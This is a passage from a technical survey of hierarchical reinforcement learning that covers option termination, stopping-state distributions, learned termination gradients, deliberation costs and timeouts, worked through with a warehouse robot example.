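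These models can also introduce errors. In the Treasure Game, the agent treated an option as certain to start if its estimated probability of starting was above 95%, and as impossible if it was below 5%. The shortest plan that brings the treasure home uses 42 options. If each had just over a 95% chance of starting, the plan would work about 12% of the time, but under the rounded model it would be certain to work. With the physical robot, the agent wrongly learned that driving to the cupboard flips a light switch in about 4% of runs, because one image had lost detail in compression.

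### What to do when the next option cannot start

The planning language used in these experiments allows an option to have uncertain outcomes but not an uncertain precondition. For the Treasure Game, Konidaris and colleagues therefore added a symbol called *notfailed*, which is true at the beginning and which every option requires. If the probability that an option can start is ρ, choosing it makes *notfailed* false with probability 1 − ρ. Once *notfailed* is false, no option can start, so the plan fails in the model.

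For the physical robot, Konidaris and colleagues instead left the state unchanged when an option could not start, which lets the agent skip that option and perhaps still reach the goal. But a failed start is evidence about where the agent is. Suppose 90% of crossings stop in the left half of the door area, and the next option can start only there. If it cannot start, the robot must be in the right half, but this model would still put it in the left half with probability 0.9. They note that the strictly correct method is to recalculate the distribution given that the option could not start, and leave this for future work.

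### Repairing plans and skills

In Konidaris's hierarchy of such models, an agent can always carry out a high-level plan one level down without going back to the planner. This depends on the sets being correct, and later research often allows for errors in them.

In *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning*, Silver, Athalye and colleagues (2022) advise against relying on the subgoal condition when the symbols leave out details that matter. In one of their tasks, a robot can use a stick to press buttons, and the symbol for holding the stick covers many grips. A low grip is better for distant buttons, but the stick's holder may block it. A skill that always produced the same grip would satisfy the subgoal condition but fail some of the tasks.

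In Silver and colleagues' method, each skill generates specific stopping states for the planner to try in simulation. If a skill does not produce its declared effect within a maximum number of steps, the planner goes back and tries other stopping states, and eventually another plan. They assume that the planner knows exactly how the environment responds to each action. With a less accurate simulator, the search may still find good plans, but it does not show where the real robot will stop.

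Keller, Tanneberg and Peters (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning*, learn both the symbols and the skills from demonstrations. Each skill runs until its declared effects hold, so if the symbols describe the state correctly, it can stop only in its effect set. The remaining danger is that it never stops. Keller and colleagues warn that some high-level plans have no workable low-level version. Their system picks the candidate plan most similar to those in the demonstrations, which makes a workable plan more likely but does not guarantee one.

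In *Automatic Encoding and Repair of Reactive High-Level Tasks with Learned Abstract Representations*, Pacheck, James and colleagues (2021) let each skill have several possible sets of effects and look for a strategy that completes the task whichever set occurs. If there is no such strategy, their system suggests new skills or changes to existing ones that would make the task possible. They demonstrated it on two robot arms, one moving blocks and the other moving vials.

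Pacheck and colleagues turn a learned density into a set by keeping the states within five standard deviations of its mean. Some cut-off is necessary because a Gaussian gives every state some probability, so its full range would rarely fit inside an initiation set. But a robot that skids once in a thousand runs may stop well outside the set if the density was fitted to its ordinary stops.

### The two halves of the door

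Even when an effect set fits inside the next initiation set, the next option may work better from some of its states than from others. Suppose that "open the door" can start anywhere in the door area. It succeeds with probability 0.99 from the left half, near the handle, and 0.80 from the right half. If a share q of crossings stop in the left half, the door opens with probability 0.80 + 0.19q:

| Where crossings stop | Probability that the door opens |
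|---|---|
| 90% left, 10% right | 0.971 |
| 10% left, 90% right | 0.819 |
| Unknown | at least 0.80 |

Suppose the start is also a small area, and that crossings from its west side produce the 90/10 mix while those from its east side produce the reverse. An engineer who always tests from the west side will correctly measure a success rate of 0.971. If the warehouse then moves the charger so that robots set out from the east side, the door will open in only 81.9% of attempts, even though neither option has changed. An engineer who doesn't know where the robots will start can safely assume only 0.80. The method of Neary and colleagues would also require this figure, because its specifications have to hold from every entry state.

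Knowing more about where crossings start allows a higher figure. Splitting the crossing into a west option and an east option gives 0.971 for one and 0.819 for the other, as long as the mix of starts within each option stays the same. If the engineer can show only that at least 70% of crossings stop in the left half, the probability that the door opens is at least 0.933.

A correct average success rate can still give wrong predictions about repeated attempts. Suppose a robot that fails to open the door stays where it is and tries once more. A model that uses only the average of 0.971 predicts two failures in a row with probability 0.029², or about 1 in 1,200. The true probability is 0.9 · 0.01² + 0.1 · 0.20², or about 1 in 240, because a robot that has failed once is probably standing in the right half. The model is not Markov, because the result of the next attempt depends on more than the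 model's current state, "at the door".

### Planning with the worst and best start in each region

Jothimurugan and colleagues developed a planning method for this problem. The user defines *subgoal regions*, which are separate sets of states that need not cover the whole state space. Each option starts in one region and ends when the agent enters any other. The high-level model, which they call an abstract decision process, has one state for each region and one action for each option.

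This process is usually not Markov. For example, suppose a robot that cannot reverse stands in a doorway. If it faces the next room, it can drive straight there, but if it faces the other way, getting there takes much longer. A separate region for each heading would not help, because there are infinitely many headings.

Their algorithm, *robust abstract value iteration*, therefore uses a range of values for each region. For a start s, an option o and a destination region s̃′, let T̃(s, o, s̃′) be the discounted probability that the option stops in s̃′, as in the multi-time model. T̃_inf(s̃, o, s̃′) is the lowest value of this over all starts in the region s̃, and T̃_sup is the highest. R̃_inf and R̃_sup are the lowest and highest expected rewards while the option runs. The algorithm solves these equations twice, once with z = inf and once with z = sup:

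Q_z(s̃, o) = R̃_z(s̃, o) + Σ T̃_z(s̃, o, s̃′) · V_z(s̃′), summed over all regions s̃′

V_z(s̃) = the largest Q_z(s̃, o) over all options o

The best value the agent can achieve with these options from any start in s̃ lies between V_inf(s̃) and V_sup(s̃). In each region, the agent picks the option with the highest Q_inf. There are finitely many regions and options, so the algorithm can store these values in a table even if the states are continuous.

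The lowest probabilities of reaching different destinations may come from different starting states, so their sum can be less than the total from any single start. The missing probability adds no value, as if it led to a failure state. The resulting estimate is cautious only because Jothimurugan and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. If a region had a negative value because collisions were likely there, using the lowest probability of reaching it would make an option look safer than it is.

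### The condition and the performance bound

Let ε_T be the largest gap between T̃_sup and T̃_inf for any pair of regions and any option, ε_R the largest gap between R̃_sup and R̃_inf, and |S̃| the number of regions. The analysis requires

|S̃| · ε_T < 1 − γ

From any single start, the discounted probabilities sum to at most γ, because every option takes at least one step. The best-case equations can add as much as ε_T for each region, so their probabilities sum to at most γ + |S̃|ε_T. If this bound is below 1, each round of the calculation shrinks the remaining error and the best-case values converge. The worst-case probabilities always sum to at most γ, so the worst-case values converge without this condition.

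Let J(ρ̃) be the expected discounted reward of the policy that the algorithm finds, and J(ρ*) that of the best policy using the same options. Under the condition, Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that

J(ρ̃) ≥ J(ρ*) − [ (1 − γ)ε_R + |S̃|ε_T ] / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γ − |S̃|ε_T) ]

If all the starts in each region behave alike, both gaps are zero and the policy is as good as the best one. As the gaps grow, the bound weakens quickly. Even with ε_R = 0, once |S̃|ε_T reaches half of 1 − γ, the possible loss equals the largest total reward that any policy could earn. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal and γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only when |S̃|ε_T is below about 0.0001.

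Differences in speed also count towards ε_T. With five regions and γ = 0.99, the condition requires ε_T to be below 0.002. Suppose an option always stops in the same region but takes ten steps from one start and eleven from another. Its two values differ by 0.99¹⁰ − 0.99¹¹, or about 0.009, which breaks the condition.

The robot's door example also exceeds the theorem's limit. Suppose there are three regions (the start, the door area and the far side of the door), γ = 0.9, and getting through the door successfully takes one step. The gap for "open the door" is then 0.9 · (0.99 − 0.80) = 0.171. Three times this is 0.513, far above the limit of 0.1. The worst-case probability of 0.80 is still correct, but the theorem no longer bounds how far the agent's policy is from the best one. A safety argument may need only the worst-case probabilities. For a fixed policy over options, an engineer can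 set γ = 1 and use the least solution of the worst-case equations as a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal.

A second theorem gives the same bound relative to the best policy of any kind, including policies that use no options. It requires deterministic movement, a single reward for reaching the goal, and regions that are *bottlenecks*, meaning every route to the goal passes through a connected sequence of them. It also assumes that each option is optimal from the most favourable start in its region. Such an option may do badly from other starts, which increases ε_T.

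### What the experiments tested

Finding the exact worst case over a continuous region is intractable, so most of the experiments use *alternating abstract value iteration*, which has no guarantee. It replaces the worst and best cases with averages over the states where the agent tends to be in each region. A new policy changes where the agent arrives, so the algorithm repeatedly learns options and a plan for the current distribution of starting states, then measures the distribution that the new plan produces.

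Jothimurugan and colleagues tested the method on two mazes of 9 and 16 rooms and on three tasks for a simulated four-legged robot, averaging results over ten training runs. It clearly outperformed earlier methods in both mazes and on a task where the robot has to push a block into a chasm to form a bridge. Performance was poor when the mix of starting states stayed fixed during training. The robot often got stuck against walls at the edges of the subgoal regions, in states where training had rarely started.

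The choice of regions also mattered. Doorways gave the highest reward in the mazes, while regions that filled whole rooms did badly, probably because the starting points within them differed too much. Small squares in the centres of the rooms let the agent learn quickly but led to longer routes. Jothimurugan and colleagues conclude that small regions are crucial and bottlenecks are less important.

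In one experiment, an obstacle placed in the middle room of the smaller maze caused one of the learned options to lead to a collision. Without retraining any options, the robust algorithm found a route around the obstacle from a small number of samples, and the robot reached the goal with high probability. But the lowest value among sampled starts can be higher than the lowest value in the whole region, so an estimate from samples is not a guaranteed worst case.

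### The order of checks

An engineer can check the stopping states of each option in a plan in the following order:

1. *Write down the declared effect set as a test on the state.* "At the door" should specify the area, and also the heading and speed if the next option depends on them. The engineer should also list which variables the option may change.
2. *Measure where the option stops from its real starts.* These are the states where the previous option stops, not the positions where a test engineer usually places the robot. Comparing the starts and stops in the log shows whether the stopping states depend on the start. The number of runs limits how rare a stray stop they can rule out.
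3. *Check that the measured stopping states lie inside the next initiation set.* If only some of them do, the engineer can split the option by its starts, make it stop in a smaller area, or train the next option to start from more states. A partial overlap would also break the composability condition of Neary and colleagues. If all the states fit, the next option's success probability should be the lowest one for any of them, unless the engineer has evidence about the mix.
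4. *Send everything else to an explicit failure state.* Suppose 985 of 1,000 crossings stop in the door area and 15 stop just short of it. Taking these frequencies as exact, the model should give the door 0.985 and the failure state 0.015, instead of dropping the stray runs and giving the door 1. With 0.80 for the next option, the plan then succeeds with a probability of at least 0.788.

The engineer should repeat the measurements whenever the policy over options changes, because a new policy can change where options start. In a plan that loops, changing one option can affect where every option in the loop starts, including itself. The plan should not include a transition out of the failure state until the engineer has tested a recovery option from the places where the stray runs stopped.

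## Learned and stochastic termination functions

So far, a designer has decided where each option should stop, but an agent can also learn the termination function β, usually by adjusting it to earn more reward. When it does, nobody declares an effect set in advance. A learned β usually gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1, so two runs that pass through the same states may stop in different places.

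### The termination gradient

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced option-critic, which many methods for learning β build on. The agent learns its intra-option policies, termination functions and value estimates together from the task's reward, and the designer chooses only the number of options. Every option can start in any state.

Suppose option o is running when the agent arrives in state s′. With probability 1 − β(s′), the option continues, and the agent expects a reward of Q(s′, o) from there on. With probability β(s′), the option ends, the policy over options chooses again, and the agent expects V(s′). The value on arrival is therefore

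U(o, s′) = (1 − β(s′)) · Q(s′, o) + β(s′) · V(s′)

If β(s′) rises slightly and nothing else changes, U changes in proportion to V(s′) − Q(s′, o). The *advantage* of the option is the same difference with the opposite sign:

A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′)

In practice, β depends on parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and changing θ also affects whether options end in later states. Both Q and V are averages of the next reward plus γ times the value on the next arrival, so differentiating U gives

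∂U(o, s′)/∂θ = −∂β(s′)/∂θ · A(s′, o) + γ · E[ ∂U(o′, s″)/∂θ ]

Here o′ is the option that runs after the decision in s′, and s″ is the next state. The equation has the same form as the one for a value function, with its first term in place of the reward. Substituting it into itself repeatedly adds up this term over all later arrivals. If J is the agent's expected discounted reward, the result is the *termination gradient*:

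∂J/∂θ = −Σ w(s, o) · ∂β(s, o)/∂θ · A(s, o), summed over all states s and options o

The weight w(s, o) is the expected discounted number of times the agent arrives in s while running o. To increase J, the agent adjusts θ after each step:

θ ← θ − α · ∂β(s′, o)/∂θ · A(s′, o)

Because of the minus sign in the gradient, the termination probability β rises where the option's advantage is negative and falls where it is positive. Interruption uses the same comparison but ends the option outright, whereas the gradient changes β gradually.

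In the four-room grid, Bacon and colleagues found that the learned options were most likely to end near the doorways, although nobody had marked these as good places to stop. On Atari games, however, the options tended to become shorter and shorter. They expected this, because an agent that can choose a new primitive action at every step can already earn the highest possible reward. Longer options cannot improve on that, so maximizing reward does not keep the termination probability β low.

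### Why the baseline matters

The advantage compares an option's value with a baseline V, which is either the value of the best option or the average value of the options the agent might choose. The choice of baseline affects whether learning raises or lowers β.

In the interruption example, the robot in the middle of the floor had an expected return of about 7.61 for continuing its crossing and 9.25 for going to the charger. If V is the maximum of these values, the crossing has an advantage of −1.64, so its β rises. The charger option has an advantage of 0, so its β stays the same. With this V, no advantage is ever positive, so β can never fall.

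Errors in the value estimates make this worse. If two options are equally good but their estimated values fluctuate, the running option's β rises whenever that option looks slightly worse than the other, but β does not fall when the option looks better again. Harutyunyan and colleagues name noisy value estimates as one reason options shrink to single actions.

Now suppose the policy over options picks the best option with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05, and V is the weighted average of their values, about 9.17. The crossing still has a negative advantage, −1.56, but the charger option now has a positive one, about 0.08, so its β falls. With this baseline, the advantages in each state average to zero over the agent's choices, so the best option has a positive advantage unless all the options the agent might choose are equally good. If the same option is best in every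 state it visits, its β falls towards zero in all of them, and it may run almost forever.

In *Diverse Exploration via InfoMax Options*, Kanagawa and Kaneko (2020) trained a version of option-critic with the average baseline and four options in a four-room grid. Three options learned to stop in overlapping areas, and the fourth was not likely to stop anywhere. Kanagawa and Kaneko suspect that the fourth option's positive advantage had driven β down.

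An option that never ends does not necessarily reduce the agent's reward in training, because it may be the best option anyway. But under call-and-return execution, a change to the policy over options takes effect only when the running option ends. If an engineer adds a rule that no option may start near a forklift, the rule has no effect on a robot whose current option keeps running.

An agent that repeatedly chooses the same option can look much like one whose option never terminates. In *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*, Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues (2017) trained simulated walking robots with two options each. In the standard tasks, the robot used one option to gain momentum at the start of the episode and never used it again. The other option may have run continuously, or it may have ended often and restarted each time. To distinguish these cases, a log needs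 to record every termination, even when the agent chooses the same option again.

### Charging for each switch

Bacon and colleagues reduced the shrinking by adding a small constant, 0.01, to the advantage. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2018), in *When Waiting Is Not an Option*, derived a similar term from a *deliberation cost*, which the agent pays each time an option ends. With a cost of η, the termination gradient contains A + η instead of A:

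θ ← θ − α · ∂β(s′, o)/∂θ · (A(s′, o) + η)

β now rises only where switching gains more than η. Longer options spread the cost over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, its average cost per discounted step is η(1 − γκ). With γ = 0.99, this is η for an option that always ends after one step and about 0.11η for one that continues with probability 0.9.

The agent can either count only the immediate penalty for each switch or include the discounted penalties for later switches in its values. The first method is simpler because the agent can keep its ordinary value estimates, but it ignores that one switch now could prevent several later ones.

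Without a deliberation cost, the probability of termination in the Atari experiments quickly rose to 100%, so every option lasted one step. With a cost, options in the maze game Amidar lasted much longer and ended mostly at intersections. The table gives the average scores over five training runs when the agent counted only immediate costs.

| η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
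| 0 | 503 | 7,543 | 366 | 12,254 |
| 0.01 | 830 | 6,170 | 399 | 25,310 |
| 0.02 | 799 | 7,799 | 390 | 22,692 |
| 0.03 | 808 | 4,986 | 382 | 20,766 |

The best deliberation cost differs between games, and in Asterix the largest cost lowers the score by a third. Small differences in score probably mean little. In an earlier version of the paper, *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017), the Asterix score without a cost was only 1,950.

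If η is larger than anything the agent could gain by switching, A + η is positive and β falls in every state. This threshold depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose the pocket beside the warehouse floor is a harmless alcove, and another option can drive the robot out and try the crossing again. Leaving is worth 9 and staying is worth 0. With η = 2 and the maximum as the baseline, A + η is −7, so β rises and the crossing learns to end there. If the designer divides all rewards by 10 without changing η, A + η becomes −0.9 + 2 = 1.1, so β falls and the robot learns to stay in the alcove. Such rescaling is common. Klissarov and colleagues divided their rewards by 10 to make training more stable, and concluded that the agent should learn η instead of using a fixed value.

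In the four-room experiments of Harutyunyan and colleagues, options trained with a deliberation cost usually ended up with a termination probability β close to 0 everywhere or close to 1 everywhere. The cost did not produce useful stopping places, and the results were very sensitive to its value.

### Training options to stop predictably

The Termination Critic of Harutyunyan and colleagues does not use the task's reward to train β. It minimises the *entropy* of the state in which an option stops, a measure of how hard that state is to predict:

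H = −Σ P(x | o) · log P(x | o), summed over all states x

P(x | o) is the probability that option o stops in x, averaged over the states where the agent starts it. All of the robot's crossings that end do so at the door, so the entropy of P(x | o) is zero. With a 5% chance of a false signal in the middle, about 5.5% of the crossings that end stop there instead, and the entropy rises to 0.31 bits.

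After each run, the algorithm adjusts β in the states that the option passed through. It tends to raise β in states where the option stops more often than in the state where this run ended, and to lower β in states where it stops less often. A correction accounts for states where the option often stops in general but not from this run's starting state.

Averaging over starts encourages the option to stop in the same place wherever it began, as the strong subgoal condition requires. Without the averaging, an option could stop in a different place for each start and still have zero entropy. The objective does not specify which state to stop in, so an option that always stopped in the middle of a crossing would score as well as one that always stopped at the door. In a small test, the algorithm favoured the states that the option visited most often. The effect set may be small, but an engineer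 still has to find out which states it contains and whether the next option can start from them.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method in the four-room grid, moving the goal every 20 episodes. The options learned to stop in small areas, though not always in a single area, and the agent learned faster than with a deliberation cost. In a separate test with hand-made options, sets of options with more predictable stopping states generally made planning faster.

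Kanagawa and Kaneko could not reliably reproduce these results with their own implementation. They propose a related objective that rewards options for stopping in different places from one another:

H(stopping state | start) − H(stopping state | start, option)

The first term is large if the agent's options lead to many different places from a given start, and the second is small if each option leads somewhere predictable. In a four-room grid, the agent learned options with clearly different stopping areas and found the best goal in most of its ten training runs. But the objective is computed separately for each start, so one option may stop in different places from different starts. The agent may explore better with such options, but a planner may need to split their initiation sets.

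### A cost that depends on the alternatives

Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, replace the fixed deliberation cost with one that depends on the state and the option. The cost aims to match how much better the running option is than its best alternative:

C(s, o) = max{ 0, Q(s, o) − max Q(s, o′) }, where the inner maximum is over all other options o′

The termination update then uses C + γA in place of A. If the running option is clearly the best, C is positive and β falls. If another option is better, C is zero and the negative advantage makes β rise.

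If the agent learned C by maximising its reward, it would set all costs to zero, because every cost lowers the total. Ammoura and colleagues therefore train C separately to match the formula. But the values also depend on C, so each changes while the agent is learning the other, and whether they converge is an open question.

The table compares the learning signals for the robot in the middle of the floor, without discounting. A positive signal lowers β, and a negative one raises it.

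| Learning rule | Signal for the crossing | Signal for the charger option |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum baseline | −1.64 | 0 |
| Average baseline, with 5% of choices going to the worse option | −1.56 | +0.08 |
| Maximum baseline, with η = 2 | +0.36 | +2 |
| Opportunity cost, with a maximum baseline | −1.64 | +1.64 |

The opportunity cost clearly separates the two options, but the direction depends on how the agent ranks them. If the agent wrongly ranks the crossing option highest in the pocket, the termination probability β falls there and the robot stays in the forklift lane.

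Ammoura and colleagues compared their method with several others in the four-room grid over ten training runs. One of the other methods uses a penalty that depends on how long options last.

| Method | Average steps to the goal | Average steps per option |
|---|---|---|
| Option-critic without a cost | 26.6 | 1.5 |
| Fixed cost, η = 0.01 | 30.2 | 2.3 |
| Cost based on duration | 68.7 | 27.3 |
| Opportunity cost | 19.1 | 3.0 |

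The options that lasted longest led to the longest routes, so duration alone is a poor measure of an option's quality. Even with the new method, options lasted only three steps on average, which is far too short to cross most rooms.

The method also adapted faster in Pinball, where the agent steers a ball around obstacles. After the goal moved, the agent reached it in 52% of the next ten episodes, compared with 18% when the cost was fixed. The results varied widely between training runs.

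### Whether learned termination helps

The reward-trained rule may not be worth keeping. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) analyses the rule that the termination gradient approaches, under which an option continues if Q(s, o) > V(s) and ends otherwise.

If the policy over options and the termination rule use the same value estimates, and V is the maximum of Q over options, then Q can never exceed V. Every option therefore ends after every step, and the agent behaves as if β were 1 everywhere.

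The two parts may use different estimates, because the policy over options needs to try options that look poor but are not well tested. Liu and Jing show what can go wrong with an agent that adds a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions. It has two options with two actions each:

1. Both actions of the good option pay 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. Both actions of the bad option always pay 1/2.
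2. The agent tries each action once, starting with the good option. With probability 1/16, both actions of the good option pay 0.
3. The agent now estimates the good option at 0 and the bad one at 1/2, and the bad one is running.
4. The bonus for the good option grows until the policy over options proposes it. But the termination rule ignores the bonus and compares 1/2 with 0, so the bad option continues.
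5. The agent never tries the good option again, so it never corrects the estimate.

*Regret* is the expected reward an agent loses by not always making the best choice. In this example, the agent's regret after T steps is at least (T − 2)/64 with the learned rule, and at most 64 ln T plus about 2 if every option ends after every step. From about 44,000 steps on, these bounds guarantee that the learned rule is worse, by a margin that keeps growing.

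The learned rule does better in other examples, such as when the best option is already running and not switching avoids the loss from trying worse ones. The result does not contradict the interruption theorem, which assumes correct values and a fixed policy over options.

Liu and Jing then trained agents in five versions of the four-room grid, with different kinds of random movement and 350 training runs for each setting. They compared learned termination with β fixed at 1, counting the average number of steps per episode at the end of training:

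| Number of options | Effect of learned termination on the number of steps |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12–24% fewer |
| 4 | Between 1% fewer and 5% more |
| 8 | 11–37% more |

Liu and Jing attribute the reversal to exploration. With eight options, the agent has more to try, so a rule that blocks switching does more harm. Their theorem does not prove this explanation, because it covers a rule that can set β to 0. The agents in the grid used the maximum baseline, which can only raise β. With neural networks in place of tables, the results had no consistent direction.

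In another experiment, each step cost the agent 1, and Liu and Jing froze the trained agents before measuring them. The agents reached the goal much faster when they had more options, whether or not they had learned when to stop:

| Number of options | Steps with learned termination | Steps with β fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962 | 963 |
| 2 | 821 | 822 |
| 4 | 377 | 384 |
| 8 | 117 | 122 |

The benefit of more options therefore did not come from letting them run for longer. Liu and Jing trace it to a fault in how the intra-option policies learn. In each state, an option quickly settles on whichever action first looked good and rarely tries another. In one version of the grid, a typical option chose a wrong action in 59% of states. With eight options, all of them were wrong in only 4% of states, so the agent usually had at least one good choice. In the original task, which rewards only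 reaching the goal, a single option needed 55 steps instead of 307 when Liu and Jing made it explore more during the second half of training.

Good performance, or an improvement from adding options, is therefore not evidence that options stop in sensible places. Liu and Jing describe the deliberation cost and the Termination Critic as stopgaps that keep β away from 1 without removing the cause. But both methods change the objective, and Liu and Jing leave open whether their argument still applies.

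If an option ends after every step, its effect set contains every state the agent can reach in one step. The high-level model is then no simpler than the original MDP, although ending after every step is not unsafe in itself.

### What a floor on β guarantees

Learned termination functions usually end in a *sigmoid*, which turns any number x into a probability:

β = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The termination probability β is never exactly 0 or 1, and it changes more slowly as it approaches either value. With a learning rate of 0.25 and an advantage of −1.64, β takes about 260 updates to rise from 0.5 to 0.99, and about 2,500 to reach 0.999.

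On a finite set of states, an option with a sigmoid β always passes the test for traps, because it has a nonzero chance of ending after every move. Passing the test does not limit how long the option takes, and the result does not extend to infinite sets of states. In software, the result can fail even on a finite set, because a computer can round a very small probability to exactly zero.

A designer can set a floor on β by replacing any value below 0.01 with 0.01. The option then has at least a 1% chance of ending at every step, so it ends with probability one, lasts at most 100 steps on average, and has at least a 99% chance of ending by step 459. This is enough for proofs that require termination with probability one or a finite average running time, but it does not guarantee the fixed limit of N steps that Ascari and colleagues assume.

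The floor also makes every state along the way a possible stopping state. On a journey of 50 steps, the option has 49 chances to stop before it arrives, so it stops early with probability 1 − 0.99⁴⁹, or about 0.39. Lowering the floor reduces these early stops but lets stuck options run for longer:

| Floor on β | Probability that a 50-step journey stops early | Steps until 99% of stuck runs have ended |
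|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 0.048 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 46,050 |

No single floor solves both problems, because the chance of ending is the same whether the option is making progress or stuck.

For the robot, a floor of 0.01 in the start, the middle and the pocket has the following effect:

| Outcome of a crossing | β as designed | With a floor of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the door | 0.978 | 0.967 |
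| Stops in the middle | 0 | 0.011 |
| Stops at the start | 0 | 0.001 |
| Stops in the pocket | 0 | 0.021 |
| Never ends | 0.022 | 0 |

The crossing option is now proper, but it reaches the door slightly less often. About half of the robots that enter the pocket are hit by a forklift before the option ends, and the rest are still in the forklift lane when it ends. The exact effect set now contains all four states, so a plan graph loses the edge from the crossing to "open the door".

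The sigmoid causes a similar problem at its upper end, because it never reaches 1. If β at the door is 0.99, the option fails to terminate on 1% of the robot's arrivals. It therefore needs a policy at the door, which the original crossing did not, and the engineer has to model what the robot does next.

### Thresholding, freezing or replacing β

Before verifying an agent with a learned β, an engineer can change the termination function to make it easier to analyse:

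| Change | Where the option can stop | Whether it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold β at 0.5 | Only where the learned β was at least 0.5 | Perhaps not, even if it did before |
| Freeze β | Wherever β is above zero, which may be everywhere | As before, but β no longer changes |
| Replace β with a fixed predicate | Only in the states the designer chose | Only if the policy reaches one of them |

*Thresholding* sets β to 1 where it was at least 0.5 and to 0 everywhere else. This removes the stray stops but can create traps. An option with β = 0.3 in every state lasts about three steps on average, but after thresholding it never ends. Thresholding also removes a floor of 0.01 on β, so the robot's crossing again stays in the pocket forever. The engineer has to test the thresholded option for traps and measure its success rate again. If β is already close to 0 or 1 everywhere, thresholding has little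 effect on any single step, but it can still remove the only way out of a trap.

*Freezing* means that the agent stops updating β before verification and uses the same β afterwards. As with interruption, any proof about the option requires a frozen β. Freezing only the part of the network that outputs β may not be enough. In the agents of Harb and colleagues, the termination functions, option policies and value estimates all use the same learned features. If the agent keeps training its value estimates, those features change, and β changes with them. The engineer also has to freeze the shared layers and the intra-option policies.

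A frozen β can still be stochastic, so the high-level model still has to include the whole stopping distribution. In a small environment, the engineer can calculate this distribution exactly. Liu and Jing made a similar calculation to measure their agents. They froze all the parameters, turned off exploration inside the options and used the known transition probabilities to calculate the number of steps to the goal from all 103 possible starts. The calculation included the agents' remaining randomness, which was choosing a random option 10% of the time. A safety check should likewise use the same sources of randomness as the agent in operation.

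With *a fixed predicate*, as in MAXQ, the designer chooses the stopping states and the agent learns only the intra-option policy. If the detector works, the option can stop only in its declared effect set, and further training cannot change this. Liu and Jing's results suggest that giving up learned termination may reduce performance only slightly, but they replaced it with β = 1 rather than a predicate, so a designer would need to test a predicate on the task itself.

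The option may still run forever if the agent learned its policy under a different β, because the policy may never have had to reach the chosen termination states. For example, if a crossing option used to stop two steps before the door, its policy may be untrained on the last two steps. The designer should therefore retrain the policy with the new predicate and then test the option for traps.

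## Setting a timeout and accounting for it in the proof

A fixed stopping predicate does not guarantee that an option ends, so designers often add a timeout, which ends the option after a set number of steps, whatever state the agent is in. The option may then end in states that its designer did not declare as stopping states, so a proof has to cover those states too.

### Why a timeout needs a clock

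A Markov option cannot time out. One fix is to use a semi-Markov option, as defined by Sutton and colleagues, whose termination can depend on everything that has happened since it started. For a timeout, the option only has to track the number of steps taken. Because this history begins when the option starts, the higher level can still treat the option as a single action whose outcome depends only on where it began.

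Alternatively, the designer can put a clock in the state. The state becomes a pair (s, t), where t counts the steps since the option started. With a limit of T steps, the new termination function is

β(s, t) = β(s) if t < T, and 1 if t = T

The robot behaves the same way under both repairs, but the clock makes the option an ordinary Markov option, so the earlier equations for the stopping distribution still apply. Every move increases t, so there are no traps and the option always ends within T steps, which is the fixed bound that Ascari and colleagues assume. The clock restarts at zero with each option, so the higher level does not need to see it.

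The clock makes the model larger. An option that can be running in n states has up to n · T pairs of state and time. The robot's crossing, with three running states and a limit of six steps, has up to 18 pairs, of which 10 can occur. An option that runs on a grid of 1,600 cells with a limit of 600 steps has up to 960,000. If the policy is fixed, the engineer does not have to store all these pairs, because time only moves forwards and the engineer can update the probabilities of the original states once per step. An agent that is still searching for the best policy under a deadline needs a value for every pair.

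Several deadlines at once are much harder to handle than one. *A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Method for Persistent Time-Sensitive Tasks* (Li and Belta, 2016) trains a simulated robot to keep visiting three regions of a 15 × 15 grid, each at least once every 40 steps. Each region has an option that ends only at a cell deep inside that region, with no step limit. Every move has a 10% chance of going in each of the three wrong directions, so the robot can reach any cell from any other under any policy. Each option therefore ends with probability one, but it may take longer than 40 steps.

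Their agent scores each run by how well its path meets the requirement. If an option ends too soon to evaluate the full requirement, the method shortens the time window to the length of the run. This keeps the choice of options Markov, but the agent no longer tracks how long ago it visited the other regions. Tracking this would require a 40-value counter for each region, which would turn the 225 cells into as many as 225 · 40³ = 14.4 million states. Li and Belta show two sample runs in which the robot behaves as intended but do not report how often it met the deadline.

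### Choosing the limit

The table shows where the robot's crossing stops under different limits. Suppose that after a timeout in the pocket, a fallback option drives the robot out of the forklift lane in three steps. The last column gives the probability that a forklift hits the robot before it leaves the lane.

| Limit in steps | Stops at the door | Times out at the start | Times out in the pocket | Hit by a forklift |
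|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.0006 |
| 4 | 0.972 | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.0010 |
| 6 | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.022 | 0.0014 |
| 100 | 0.978 | about 0 | 0.022 | 0.0138 |

No more robots would reach the door with a limit of five steps than with a limit of four, because a robot can reach it only after an even number of steps. A limit of five would also leave 0.6% of the robots in the middle of the floor instead of at the start.

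The chance that an unfinished run will still reach the door is a better guide to the time limit than the average running time. For the robot, this chance is 78% after two steps, 22% after four and 2% after six. By then, nearly all the remaining runs are in the pocket, where waiting only exposes the robot to forklifts. Out of 10,000 crossings, raising the limit from 6 to 100 steps gets about five more robots to the door but causes about 124 more collisions.

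The shortest limit causes the fewest collisions in this example, but it also stops 10% of crossings, compared with 2.2% for a limit of six. This matters little if a robot that times out at the start can try again, but if every timeout calls a worker, the worker gets more than four times as many calls.

The engineer should measure running times under the conditions in which the robot will work. A limit based on times measured in an empty warehouse may stop many crossings that would have succeeded in a busy one.

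### Adding the timed-out outcome and a fallback

Before the timeout, "cross to the door" could stop only at the door. With a limit of six steps, it has three outcomes, and the high-level model needs all of them:

- It stops at the door with probability 0.9778.
- It times out in the pocket with probability 0.0217.
- It times out at the start with probability 0.0005.

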